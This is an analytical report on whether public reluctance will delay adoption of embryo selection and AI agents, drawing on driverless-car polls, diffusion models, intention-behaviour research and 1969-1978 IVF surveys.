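# Public Acceptance as a Limit on the Adoption of Cognitive Enhancement and AI Agents

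## What public acceptance is and where it can slow a technology

Public acceptance of a technology is people's willingness to use it or to let others use it. Firms and governments try to measure it, mostly by polling, because a technology that works can still go years without customers or permission. It is an open question whether low acceptance will delay cognitive enhancement (interventions that raise the mental ability of healthy people or their children) and AI agents (AI systems that take actions towards a goal). Many people say they would refuse these technologies. People said the same of some earlier technologies and then used them, so a forecaster has to decide how much delay to expect from such statements.

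Driverless cars show why that is hard. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults, and 71% expected to feel uncomfortable, or not very comfortable, as passengers in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). That spring Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, passed 500,000 rides a week with no human driver, according to Alphabet's chief executive (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*). These were paid rides, and the weekly number had doubled in less than a year (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*).

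The two figures are compatible. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so the 7% who told Pew they would be extremely or very comfortable come to about 19 million people, and a small fraction of them could take half a million rides a week. A service can grow for years with only a minority willing to use it, so the poll is more relevant to how far the growth can go. Even for that it is an imperfect guide, because the Pew Research Center (2026) asked "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?", and people who feel nervous may still ride.

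### The terms

Acceptance covers two attitudes, willingness to use a technology and tolerance of other people using it. A woman in Phoenix who would never ride in a robotaxi may still not mind them on her street. Polls sometimes measure neither attitude. Gizmodo reports a Gallup finding that 31% of Americans expect driverless cars to be common within five years, while 19% think it likely that they will own or lease one within the next 20 years. The 31% is a prediction about society, which people can make even if they want the technology banned. The 19% is a stated intention, meaning what people tell a survey they would do.

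Reluctance is unwillingness that would remain even if the product worked, was affordable and was legal. Someone is reluctant if she turns down a cheap, legal ride in a driverless car she agrees is safe because she wants a person at the wheel. Someone waiting for a better safety record hasn't shown reluctance in this sense, since he may ride once the record satisfies him. Pew's 71% includes an unknown mix of both groups, so it doesn't establish a minimum number who would refuse a driverless car proven safe.

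Adoption is a person, firm or agency deciding to use a technology, as when a commuter in San Francisco starts taking a robotaxi to work. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population over time. Waymo's growth from 250,000 to 500,000 weekly rides is a small example. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) uses the two terms in much the same way and warns that the number of users can overstate how much a technology is used. In August 2024, about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. A forecaster therefore needs to name a threshold, the level of use at which a technology has the effect in question, and compare it with the adoption ceiling, the largest share of a population that would ever use the technology under given conditions. If the threshold is below the ceiling, reluctance can delay the effect but cannot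 prevent it.

This report uses embryo selection as its standard example of cognitive enhancement. Parents using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) choose among their embryos with the help of a polygenic score. In IVF, an egg is fertilised outside the body and the embryo is placed in the womb. A polygenic score predicts a trait from many genetic variants that each have a small effect. Cognitive enhancement, as used here, does not include medicine for an ill child or treatment that restores a lost ability.

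An AI agent carries out tasks as well as describing them. A chatbot that recommends a restaurant is not an agent in this sense, but the Google search feature Pichai mentions, which books the table, is a modest one. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving each step. An agent that fills a shopping basket and waits for its owner to press "buy" has less autonomy than one that also pays. The distinction between using an agent and giving it autonomy matters for forecasting, because reluctant people may still use agents but insist on approving their actions.

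### Four places where reluctance can act

Public reluctance can stop a technology at the funding and research stage, before there is anything to sell. Voters may object to public money for a line of research, scientists may decline to pursue it, and investors may stay away because they expect customers to reject the product. The best-known attempt in AI is the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a pause on "giant AI experiments". Safety concerns have dominated public discussion of AI about once a year since then, according to *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026). Refusal at this stage delays all the later ones, and it is hard to measure afterwards because a product that was never built has no users to survey.

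Waymo's investors have discounted public unease. The Alphabet division that houses Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, so the business depends on investors who are willing to wait for a return. Waymo raised $16 billion in February, the month of Pew's survey, and borrowed another $5 billion in October, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*.

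**Legal permission.** Legislatures, regulators and city councils can forbid a use or attach conditions to it. In the autumn of 2026 the Minneapolis City Council considered an ordinance that would require a human safety monitor in every robotaxi. The mayor criticised the measure and could veto it (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday*, 2026). Rogelberg (2026), in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*, connects the proposal with public worry and notes that the monitors would earn at least the minimum wage. Such a rule permits the technology but removes much of the reason for using it, because an operator that must pay a monitor saves little by not having a driver. An analyst who looked only at prices would then record this effect of public reluctance as a cost problem.

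Polls come closest to measuring the acceptance that affects adoption when each person decides alone whether to use a technology. But they don't capture the circumstances in which people actually choose, such as a late train, a long queue for an ordinary taxi, or a friend who has already ordered the car.

**Use inside organisations.** A firm's adoption of an AI agent depends on the manager who buys it, the lawyers who worry about liability and the staff who have to work with it, and any of them can be reluctant. A hospital may license an agent that its doctors ignore, and a bank's compliance office may forbid one that thousands of clerks would like to have. Employees may also dislike an agent but use it every day because it is part of their job. People may therefore use agents much more at work than they would choose to at home. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani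 and Narayanan, 2026) lists regulation, professional norms, organisational inertia and political pushback among the things that reduce AI's impact. Inertia is not reluctance as defined above, because a firm that has not yet changed its procedures has not necessarily refused the technology.

The four places also affect one another. Driverless cars improved through repeated rounds of driving on real roads and collecting data, and Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the two decades this took to safety limits on each round. Keeping such cars off the road, for whatever reason, therefore slows their development as well as their use.

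### Veto points and scattered consumers

A veto point is a person or body whose refusal alone can stop use in some place. Suppose a city has one million adults whose opinions match Pew's national survey, so that 23% would be at least somewhat comfortable in a driverless car and 71% would not. If each person decides alone, a driverless taxi service has about 230,000 potential riders, which is plenty for a taxi company. If the city council bans the cars because of the 71%, the service has none. The same poll is consistent with both outcomes. The outcome depends on whether people who would not ride also want to stop others from riding, so willingness to use a technology and willingness to let others use it need to be measured separately.

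Each additional body that can veto a technology lowers its chance of approval. If four bodies must all agree, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all four agree is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

A veto point also changes whose opinion counts. After labour leaders objected, the Massachusetts governor's office dropped a provision that would have legalised robotaxi services (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, drawing on the Boston Globe). The objectors included the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers, about 1% of the state's population. If these workers had only declined to ride, Waymo's revenue would hardly have changed, but as an organised bloc of voters they were enough to stop the provision. They were at least partly protecting their livelihoods, so the episode is better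 evidence of the power of organised opposition than of public reluctance.

Vetoes are limited too, since most apply in only one territory. The mayor, the taxi lobby and the unions have kept Waymo out of New York City, but it operates in ten other American cities, according to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026). A veto can also be lifted in a day, whereas consumers change their minds one at a time. When California's utilities regulator approved Waymo's expansion in August 2026, the area the company reports on grew from five counties to 18, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo said service would follow gradually. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that by November, transport officials in San Diego, one of the new counties, were asking for more local control over driverless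 vehicles. They were in effect asking for a veto of their own, so a forecaster cannot treat the list of bodies that hold one as fixed.

### When a delay is long enough to matter

A delay of five years may be decisive or irrelevant, depending on what else happens in those years. Three yardsticks help to tell which.

The first is the expected arrival of advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has put "powerful AI" one or two years away, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, thought embryo selection might have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. A child born from a selected embryo in 2027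 turns 25 in 2052. On Amodei's estimate, that is far too late to affect how advanced AI turns out, so a further ten-year delay from public opposition would make no difference. If advanced AI arrives in 2066 instead, the first such adults have 14 working years before it, and a ten-year delay leaves them four. For AI agents, delay matters more if advanced AI arrives soon, because two years of public hesitation could last until advanced AI arrives on Amodei's estimate but would be a small part of a wait of several decades.

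Governments tend to judge delays by comparing themselves with rival countries. Speaking at the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump said that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, a remark that Sinha quotes as an example of language that misdirects AI policy. If AI is a race, only the difference between two countries' delays matters. If public reluctance delayed the adoption of AI agents by three years in the United States and one year in China, the gap would be two years, but a three-year delay in both countries would leave no gap. This comparison also assumes that the advantage comes from wide use. If it comes from having the strongest model, a few laboratories and ministries can secure it even if the public doesn't use AI agents.

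Delay is harmful by both of those measures, but by the third it may be beneficial, because it can leave time for safety research and for institutions to adapt. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, finds that the infrastructure for responsible AI is growing but not keeping pace with deployment. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. They object when preserving the status quo becomes the aim, and give as an example the resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. The value of the extra time depends on what is delayed and whether anyone uses the time. If shoppers avoid AI agents while laboratories continue to train stronger models, safety researchers gain little, and courts, schools and employers may later have to deal with a more capable system after less practice.

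### Two expectations about how opposition ends

Opposition to a technology may fade once it works, because people who could only imagine it see a neighbour use it without anything terrible happening. If so, polls from before the launch have little value, and reluctance should delay adoption by a few years at most after a working product reaches the market. Pew's survey fits this view, since 40% of adults who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, against 5% of those who had not. But people who were already comfortable are also more likely to have taken a ride, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

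The rival expectation is that norms and institutions determine how quickly people adopt a technology. Laws, professional rules, work habits and ideas of what is proper change slowly even when the product is good, so use should stay low, or differ widely between places with the same product, long after the technical problems are solved. The trend in opinion about AI as a whole fits this view better. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, even though AI systems became far more capable over that period. However, many of those who are concerned may still use AI regularly.

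Private objections could fade within a few years while the rules take 20 to change. Slow adoption would not by itself show that reluctance caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that electric power took about 40 years from Edison's first central generating station to show up in American productivity figures. Factory owners did not object to electricity, but they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work before it paid.

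## How to estimate the delay that reluctance causes

Slow adoption can have causes other than reluctance, as it did with electricity, so an analyst has to compare actual adoption with an estimate of how fast the technology would have spread if nobody had objected. The analyst first chooses an outcome and a threshold, then finds the date by which the product worked, was affordable and was legal. The analyst then compares actual use after that date with the estimate and looks for the causes of the gap.

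In an imaginary example, an inventor announces a kitchen robot in January 2000 that cooks dinner while its owners are out. It burns the food until 2010, costs as much as a car until 2014, and can't legally be left running in an empty house until January 2015. In March 2019, a tenth of households own one. Buyers' reluctance can account for at most the last 4.2 of those roughly 19 years, because ordinary households couldn't buy a robot worth having for the first 14 years and couldn't legally go out while it cooked for one more. The delay caused by reluctance is shorter still, since no product reaches a tenth of households immediately.

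### The outcome and the threshold

The threshold should depend on the question the analyst wants to answer. A manufacturer may need one household in fifty to buy a robot before it covers its costs. A restaurant chain worried about its revenue cares how many dinners the robots cook, since unused robots don't reduce that revenue. The same reluctance can delay the point at which the manufacturer covers its costs by months and the effect on restaurants by years. An analyst who picks the threshold after seeing the sales figures can make the estimated delay almost as long or as short as she likes.

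The choice of population can also cause errors. Couples who want no children have no use for embryo selection, so counting them as refusers exaggerates reluctance. Counting only clinic patients understates it, because people who dislike the idea don't go to the clinic.

### When the product was ready

A product is ready on the latest of three dates: when it works, when its intended users can afford it, and when they can legally use it. The most damaging mistake is to start measuring the delay before then and count technical immaturity as reluctance. Suppose that in 2008, when the kitchen robot still burns the food, 80% of people tell a pollster they would not have one. Ten years later the robot no longer burns the food, and many of them own one. Their purchases are no evidence that reluctance fades, because their 2008 answer was a sensible response to the machine as it was then.

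The date when a product "worked" should therefore rest on a test of performance under ordinary conditions, such as a robot's error rate in an average kitchen. A prototype, a press launch or a demonstration by the inventor comes too early. Sales shouldn't determine the date either, because treating a lack of sales as proof that the product didn't work rules out reluctance by definition. The date may also differ by place and by group. A driverless car that works in a dry, sunny city may not work in snow, and a treatment that the rich can afford may be too expensive for everyone else for another decade. In such cases, estimating the delay separately for each place or group is better than averaging them.

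Analysts can also make the reverse mistake and blame immature technology for a delay that reluctance caused. If frightened regulators demand that a robot be ten times safer than a human cook, engineers may spend years on a product that was already good enough, and the record will show only that it was "not ready". Reluctance can also deprive a technology of the sales that would have made it cheap. No rule settles these cases, but analysts can compare the standard the new product had to meet with the standard for whatever it replaced, and count the extra time spent meeting a higher standard as delay that reluctance may have caused.

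An estimate should count legal delays separately, because a ban may reflect public hostility, a real safety problem, or a competitor's lobbying. The robot became affordable in January 2014 and legal in January 2015, so the fire regulations delayed it by one year. Whether that year counts as delay from reluctance depends on why the regulators waited.

### Use without reluctance

Nobody can observe how the kitchen robot would have sold if no one had objected to it, so the analyst has to estimate this from the sales of other products. Good comparisons are products that cost about as much, that people buy about as often and that require similar changes from their users, but that did not provoke the same objections. A dishwasher is a better comparison for the kitchen robot than a smartphone is.

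Analysts may choose whichever comparison supports the answer they want. A partial remedy is a forecasting method called structured analogies. *Demand Forecasting II* (Armstrong and Green, 2017) describes a version in which about ten experts each list similar past situations, rate how similar they are, and match the outcome of each to a possible outcome of the new case. An administrator then takes the outcome of each expert's top-rated analogy and uses the most common one as the forecast. In eight real conflicts, this was 41% more accurate than experts' unaided judgement. A similar procedure had less than half the error of regression models in a test on 19 unreleased films, but for two government programmes, one of which encouraged students to buy laptops, it was only 8% more accurate than unaided judgement. None of these tests involved the spread of a contested technology over decades, so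 they support writing down the comparisons before looking at the result more than they support any particular estimate of delay.

If the same product is sold at the same price in two places that differ mainly in their attitudes toward it, the difference in use is a fair first estimate of the effect of reluctance. As long as there is a waiting list because makers can't meet demand, the people who refuse the product are not yet slowing its adoption.

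### Who or what caused the gap

The residual left after the comparison includes the effects of everything the analyst failed to measure. Some households had never heard of the robot, some had just bought a new oven, and some lived a long way from a shop, so attributing the whole residual to reluctance would be a serious error. The analyst needs positive evidence of refusal, such as people turning down an offer of the finished product at a price they could afford, a recorded vote, or a manager's written decision not to buy. The residual is then an upper limit on the delay from reluctance, and the documented refusals provide a lower limit.

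Causes can also overlap. If a city bans a product that hardly anyone there would have bought, the ban reduces adoption only slightly, and an analyst who attributes the full shortfall once to the ban and again to consumers' reluctance has counted it twice.

### What a poll is worth

Polls are often the only evidence about a technology that is not yet on sale. Psychologists have spent decades testing whether people do what they say they intend to, mostly with health behaviour such as exercise and cancer screening. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behaviour across 422 studies, so intentions account for about 28% of the variation in behaviour. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) draws on a partly different set of 465 studies and puts the correlation at 0.42. It was 0.22 in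 the studies that controlled for past behaviour. Some of the correlation thus comes from people who intend to keep doing what they already do, which cannot help predict whether people will adopt a technology that nobody has used yet.

Correlations cannot show that intentions cause behaviour, so Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments in which researchers raised the intentions of a randomly chosen group. Conner and Norman report that intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. A campaign that makes people keener on a technology should therefore raise its use by less than it raises the poll numbers.

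People who refuse matter most in a study of reluctance. Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues (2015), in *Implementation intentions*, cite a review of exercise, condom use and cancer screening in which a median of 47% of those who intended to act did not, while only 7% of those who did not intend to act did. On these figures, refusing predicts behaviour much better than intending to act does, which counts against the idea that most people who refuse later change their minds.

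But even a low conversion rate matters when many people refuse. Suppose 10% of people say they will use a technology and 90% say they will not. At the rates in that review, the willing would supply 5.3 users per hundred people and the unwilling 6.3, so more than half of all users would come from the group that said no. The conversion rate is uncertain. *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, a meta-analysis of exercise research, quotes figures in which 4.2% of all participants exercised without having intended to and 26.0% neither intended to exercise nor did so. This means about 14% of those who didn't intend to exercise did so anyway, double the rate in the earlier review. Using the exercise figures for both groups gives the hypothetical technology about 17 users per hundred people instead of 12.

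The health studies also concern familiar acts that change little between the survey and the follow-up. Intentions predict behaviour best when they are stable. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people with stable intentions and 0.27 among those whose intentions shifted. Someone polled about embryo selection may never have thought about it before, so there is little reason to expect her answer, whether yes or no, to last ten years.

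### Purchase intentions and real money

Research on shopping is closer to the problem because it includes new products and the outcome is a purchase. *Consumers’ Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012) reviews 60 years of this research and concludes that intentions predict sales, but imperfectly. They are useful for forecasting sales of existing products. *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar, 2000) found that combining several intention-based methods cut forecast error by about one-third compared with extending past sales trends.

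In *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?*, Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta (1997) studied when such surveys are accurate. Their 2007 version reports that intentions are more closely linked to sales for existing products than for new ones, for durable goods than for things people buy every week, and over short periods than over long ones. Polls about cognitive enhancement or AI agents lack at least two of these advantages, since the products are new and the forecasts run for years.

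*Stated intentions and purchase behavior* (Sun and Morwitz, 2010) gives three reasons why people's purchases differ from their stated intentions. People misreport what they intend, their intentions change when prices or incomes change, and even a sincere, stable intention can fail because the product is out of stock. These errors do not cancel out across a large sample. Respondents often exaggerate their demand for new products, especially high-tech ones, and tend to under-report behaviour that they think others will disapprove of. A poll could therefore understate demand for selecting embryos for intelligence, though nobody can tell from the poll alone whether it does.

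Armstrong and Green, by contrast, cite evidence that intention surveys give unbiased forecasts of demand and need no correction. But they also warn that response error is especially severe when the product category is new to respondents, as it is here. It seems safer to assume some bias and leave its direction open.

People may also be less likely to say they will buy a product simply because it is new. In a dissertation based on three field studies, Alexander (2008) found that consumers formed fewer long-term intentions to buy really new products than improved versions of familiar ones. A low figure in a poll about a novel technology may therefore be partly due to unfamiliarity, and may be a poor measure of objections to that technology in particular.

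Economists use the term hypothetical bias for the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. List and Gallet pooled experiments in 2001 and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three on average. A 2005 meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues found a median ratio of only 1.35, though a few studies reported enormous exaggeration. If 30% of people say they would pay a given price, the true share could be well below that, but an analyst can't simply divide the 30% by three, because the ratios concern amounts of money rather than shares of people. Survey answers don't commit people to act, and far fewer people took the predictive test for Huntington's disease than had said they would.

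An analyst who can commission a poll can improve it by asking for a probability instead of a yes or no, and converting the answers with a scale based on earlier purchases, as Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002) recommend in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting*. Armstrong and Green suggest a range from 0 (almost no chance) to 10 (practical certainty), together with a short and accurate description of the product. To isolate reluctance, the description should state that the product works, costs no more than what it replaces and is legal. People who still answer 0 are reluctant in the strict sense if they believe the description, but many will not believe it. Asking the same people again a year later shows how stable their answers are, though the questions may themselves change behaviour. In *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behavior*,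 Wood, Conner and colleagues found across 116 tests that questions about intentions raised the behaviour in question by 0.24 standard deviations.

Questions about other people sometimes forecast better than questions about oneself. Armstrong and Green report that 217 surveys between 1932 and 2012, which asked Americans how they expected others to vote, correctly predicted the winner of the presidential election 89% of the time. Over the seven elections from 1992 to 2016, such surveys had less than half the error of polls of voting intentions. Questions like Gallup's about whether driverless cars will be common may therefore have some forecasting value, even though they do not measure acceptance. But people have seen many elections and know how their neighbours lean, while they have no comparable experience of a technology that has yet to arrive.

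### "Should it be allowed?" and "Would you use it?"

Answers to "would you use it?" help estimate the adoption ceiling, while answers to "should it be allowed?" help estimate when the product will become legal. Suppose that of 100 people, 25 would buy the kitchen robot and want it legal, 35 would not buy it but would let others do so, 35 would not buy it and do not want it legal, and 5 would buy it but favour a ban. The ceiling is then 30, and a majority of 60 supports legality. If 20 of the 35 who would let others buy it come to favour a ban, the ceiling stays at 30 but support for legality falls to 40, short of a majority.

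The five who would buy what they want to ban may have consistent views. A parent might wish that nobody gave their children an advantage at school, and still refuse to let her own child be the only one without it. Pollsters who ask only about permission or only about use would miss her either as a customer or as a voter. They can find such people only by asking the same respondents both questions and publishing the combinations.

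### Rogers's adopter groups and the Bass model

To estimate a delay from a ceiling on adoption, an analyst needs a description of how use grows over time. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers sorted adopters by how early they start: the first 2.5% are innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters, the next 34% the early majority, the following 34% the late majority and the last 16% laggards. He set the boundaries at fixed distances from the mean of a bell curve of adoption dates. The percentages cover only those who eventually adopt, so the scheme leaves out people who never will. No one can confidently assign people to groups until the technology has finished spreading.

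Frank Bass, a marketing scientist, published a model in 1969 that gives the speed as well as the order. Let F be the share of eventual users who have already adopted. Then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The factor (1 − F) is the share of eventual users who have not yet adopted, and (p + qF) is the rate at which they adopt. The term p represents adoption without social influence, by people who respond to advertising or to the product itself. The term qF represents adoption through social influence, which grows as more people have the product. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990) pooled 213 published applications of such models and found average values of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. With these values, the remaining users adopt at a rate of 3% a year at the start. Once half of the eventual users have adopted, the rate is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.22, or 22% a year. New adoption peaks after about six years and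 then declines because fewer people are left to adopt.

Separating the variables and integrating from F = 0 gives the time needed to reach any level of F:

t = ln[(1 + (q/p)F)/(1 − F)]/(p + q)

If everyone is a potential user, reaching 10% of the population means F = 0.10. The fraction is then (1 + 12.67 × 0.10)/0.90 = 2.52, its logarithm is 0.92, and dividing by 0.41 gives about 2.3 years. If only 40% of people would ever use the product, 10% of the population is a quarter of the eventual users, so F = 0.25 and the time is about 4.2 years. Reluctance therefore delays reaching 10% by 1.9 years. With a 40% ceiling, adoption can never reach 50% of the population.

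Reluctance can also delay adoption without making people refuse for good. In the model, halving both p and q doubles the time needed to reach any given level of adoption. The table gives the years needed to reach several thresholds.

| Share of population using the product | Everyone a potential user | Only 40% potential users | Everyone a potential user, p and q halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
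| 20% | 3.6 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 4.7 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| 50% | 6.6 | never | 13.1 |

A low ceiling causes more delay as the threshold approaches it, from 1.9 years at 10% of the population to 4.4 years at 30%. The delay also depends on which kind of adoption reluctance weakens. Halving p alone, as when the first buyers are timid, moves the 10% date from 2.3 to 3.5 years, while halving q alone, as when owners don't recommend the product, moves it only to 2.7. Halving q matters more at high thresholds, where it moves the 50% date to 9.6 years, compared with 8.4 when p is halved. A legal ban postpones the start, so it adds its full length to every figure in the table.

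### Weaknesses of the model

The kitchen robot reached a tenth of households 4.2 years after it became legal, exactly as the model predicts with a 40% ceiling. If everyone is a potential user but p is 0.01 instead of 0.03, perhaps because the makers barely advertised, reaching 10% takes 4.3 years. The two cases would be hard to tell apart from sales figures alone, so the match with the 40% ceiling does not prove that 60% of households refuse the robot.

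The ceiling is especially hard to estimate from early data. Suppose one product will eventually reach everyone (p = 0.03, q = 0.38) and another will stop at 40% of the population (p = 0.075, q = 0.425). Both start by gaining 3% of the population a year. When each has reached 5% of the population, they are gaining 4.7% and 4.5% a year, a difference that one bad month could hide. Van den Bulte and Lilien showed in 1997 that estimates from short runs of data tend to put the ceiling too close to the level of use already reached. Mahajan, Muller and Bass had warned in 1990 that by the time there are enough data for reliable estimates, it is too late to use them for forecasting.

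Analysts can eventually distinguish refusal from hesitation by how the shortfall in use changes over time. Under a 40% ceiling with normal p and q, use falls short of the no-reluctance forecast by 60% at every date. If people are only slow to adopt, with p and q halved, the shortfall is about 64% after four years and 18% after twenty. Analysts can look for this narrowing in IVF, which has been in use for decades, but it is far too soon to do so for AI agents.

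The ceiling also rises as prices fall, the product improves, and people who refused it in a survey see a friend use it. A ceiling of 40% may become 70% ten years later, and an accident or a scandal can lower it. Bass's original equation has a fixed ceiling and no term for price, supply or abandonment, so a shortage of robots would look like a lack of willing buyers, and owners who give up would still count as users. The equation also leaves out people talking each other out of adopting, because social influence in it can only speed adoption.

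The average values of p and q probably make normal diffusion look faster than it is, because researchers mostly fit the model to products that succeeded. Failed products leave little data to fit. Buyers of the successful products also hesitated, so a delay measured against the averages is only the delay beyond ordinary hesitation. An analyst should repeat the calculation with several comparison products and give a range.

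### Summing up a case

The result for any technology can be recorded as three entries: years lost, share of users lost, and who refused. Years lost is the actual time from the ready date to a stated threshold, minus the time expected without reluctance, with any delay from a ban listed separately. If the technology has not reached the threshold, this entry is the minimum number of years lost so far, or "never" if there is good evidence of a ceiling below the threshold. Share of users lost is the proportion of expected users who are not using the product at a stated date, where expected users are the people who would use it if there were no reluctance. The last entry records which consumers, professionals, employers, legislators or regulators refused the technology, and whether they refused it for themselves or for others.

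If interviews confirm the 40% ceiling for the kitchen robot, then households' refusals delayed its reaching the 10% threshold by 1.9 years and reduced its number of users by 60%. The fire authority's refusal added another year of delay, which counts as reluctance only if the authority was responding to public unease rather than a real risk of fire.

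## IVF: opposition before the first birth and use afterwards

Writers who expect opposition to new reproductive technology to fade usually point to IVF. Louise Brown, the first child conceived outside the body, was born in Oldham, England, on 25 July 1978. Ronald Bailey, in Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*, writes that revulsion "swiftly gave way to approval" after the birth, and he expects genetic enhancement to follow the same course. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against designer babies, disputes this account in *Happy Birthday Louise*. It recalls that the birth brought wonder and hope, and complains that "some people are trying to rewrite the history". The disagreement matters for forecasting because IVF cannot show that public hostility fades if the public was not hostile to begin with.

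### The surveys of 1969 and 1978

The evidence that opinion changed comes from two American surveys. Louis Harris and Associates ran the first for Life magazine in April 1969, soon after the physiologist Robert Edwards and his colleagues reported fertilising human eggs in a laboratory. According to slides by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (Bostrom, in *Genetic Interventions*), 18% would have used IVF themselves for infertility and 35% approved of it "for disease/disability". Gallup ran the second from 4 to 7 August 1978, ten days after the first IVF birth, and 53% said they would use it.

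Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) overstate the evidence for this change in *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, published in Science. They attribute the 1969 and 1978 results to "the same poll" and say that over 60% in 1978 both supported IVF and would consider using it. Two rival firms did the polling, and in 1978, 60% favoured IVF and 53% would have used it. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2014 book on infertility for these claims, not the surveys. The error matters because one pollster repeating one question would be much stronger evidence of a change in opinion.

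An appendix to the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a report to the US health department, reprints Gallup's questions in full. Interviewers described the procedure and added that the baby was "born like other babies". They explained that some people opposed it as "not natural" and that others favoured it because it gave a child to couples who could not otherwise have one, then asked "Which point of view comes closer to your own?" 60% were in favour, 27% were opposed and 13% had no opinion. Interviewers next asked people to suppose that they were married, wanted a child and could not have one. Asked whether they "would or would not be willing to undergo this procedure", 36% said they would not. Kiefer (2003), in the firm's own retrospective, *Gallup Brain*, reports nearly the same level of opposition, 28%,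 and gives the sample as 2,684 adults interviewed by telephone, where the 1978 report gives only a minimum of 1,500.

The 1969 questions are far less certain. Bostrom gives short labels instead of the questions' wording. Meyer and colleagues say that most Americans objected to IVF, and Bailey says that a majority thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". None of the three gives a sample size or says how many people were undecided.

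The wording of a question can change such figures considerably. Harris telephoned 1,501 American women on almost the same days as Gallup's poll, and the Ethics Advisory Board reprinted both sets of results.

| Survey | Respondents | What they were asked | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, April 1969 | Americans, number not given | Personally use IVF for infertility (summary label) | 18% | not given |
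| Gallup, 4–7 August 1978 | At least 1,500 adults | Willing to undergo it if married and unable to have a wanted child | 53% | 36% |
| Harris, 4–6 August 1978 | 1,501 women | Consider using it if unable to have a baby | 48% | 44% |
| Harris, 4–6 August 1978 | 1,501 women | Prefer it to adoption | 21% | 57% preferred adoption |

The share choosing IVF fell from 48% to 21% when Harris offered adoption as an alternative. If the 1969 question also brought adoption to mind, the 18% from that year should be compared with the 21%, and willingness hardly changed. If it did not, willingness rose by 30 points or more. The original questionnaire would show which comparison is right, and anyone who relies on the 18% should check it first.

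Even if the rise was real, the birth may not have caused it. Two surveys nine years apart cannot show whether support jumped in July 1978 or climbed steadily from 1969. Some of the rise may have been gradual. Bailey himself reports that by 1976 as many as 500,000 American children owed their birth to donor insemination, so medical help with conception was no longer strange. Younger people were also more willing to use IVF. In Gallup's survey, 64% of adults under 30 would have used it, compared with 42% of those aged 50 and over. If a fifth of the adult population was replaced in nine years, that difference alone would have added about four points.

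People in 1969 were also judging something that did not yet exist. Life's cover that year showed a fetus with its umbilical cord and placenta in a Petri dish, according to a University of Cambridge page on the magazines of the period. A reader who rejected that was rejecting something different from the treatment Louise Brown's mother received. People also had reasonable doubts about safety. As late as August 1978, 63% of the women Harris interviewed wanted doctors to hold off on IVF until tests had established its effect on birth defects.

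### Personal use, permission and public money

Unlike most pollsters, Gallup published how people's opinions of IVF related to their willingness to use it. Of the people who favoured IVF, 83% said they would have used it and 11% said they would not. Of those who opposed it, 6% said they would have used it and 90% said they would not. About 50% of all adults therefore favoured IVF and would have used it, 24% opposed it and would not have used it, 7% favoured it for other people only, and fewer than 2% opposed it but would have used it.

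In the Harris survey, only 52% of women approved of IVF, but 85% thought it should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children. A ban on treating such couples would have had little public support in the summer of 1978. Far fewer women would have extended IVF to unmarried couples (21%) or to lesbians or homosexuals (11%).

Gallup also reported that federal funding of the research "would meet with the approval of most Americans", although it had not asked about money. Harris asked directly about federal funding that same weekend, and 50% of women opposed it while 42% were in favour. Many people were evidently content for others to have IVF as long as the government did not pay to develop it.

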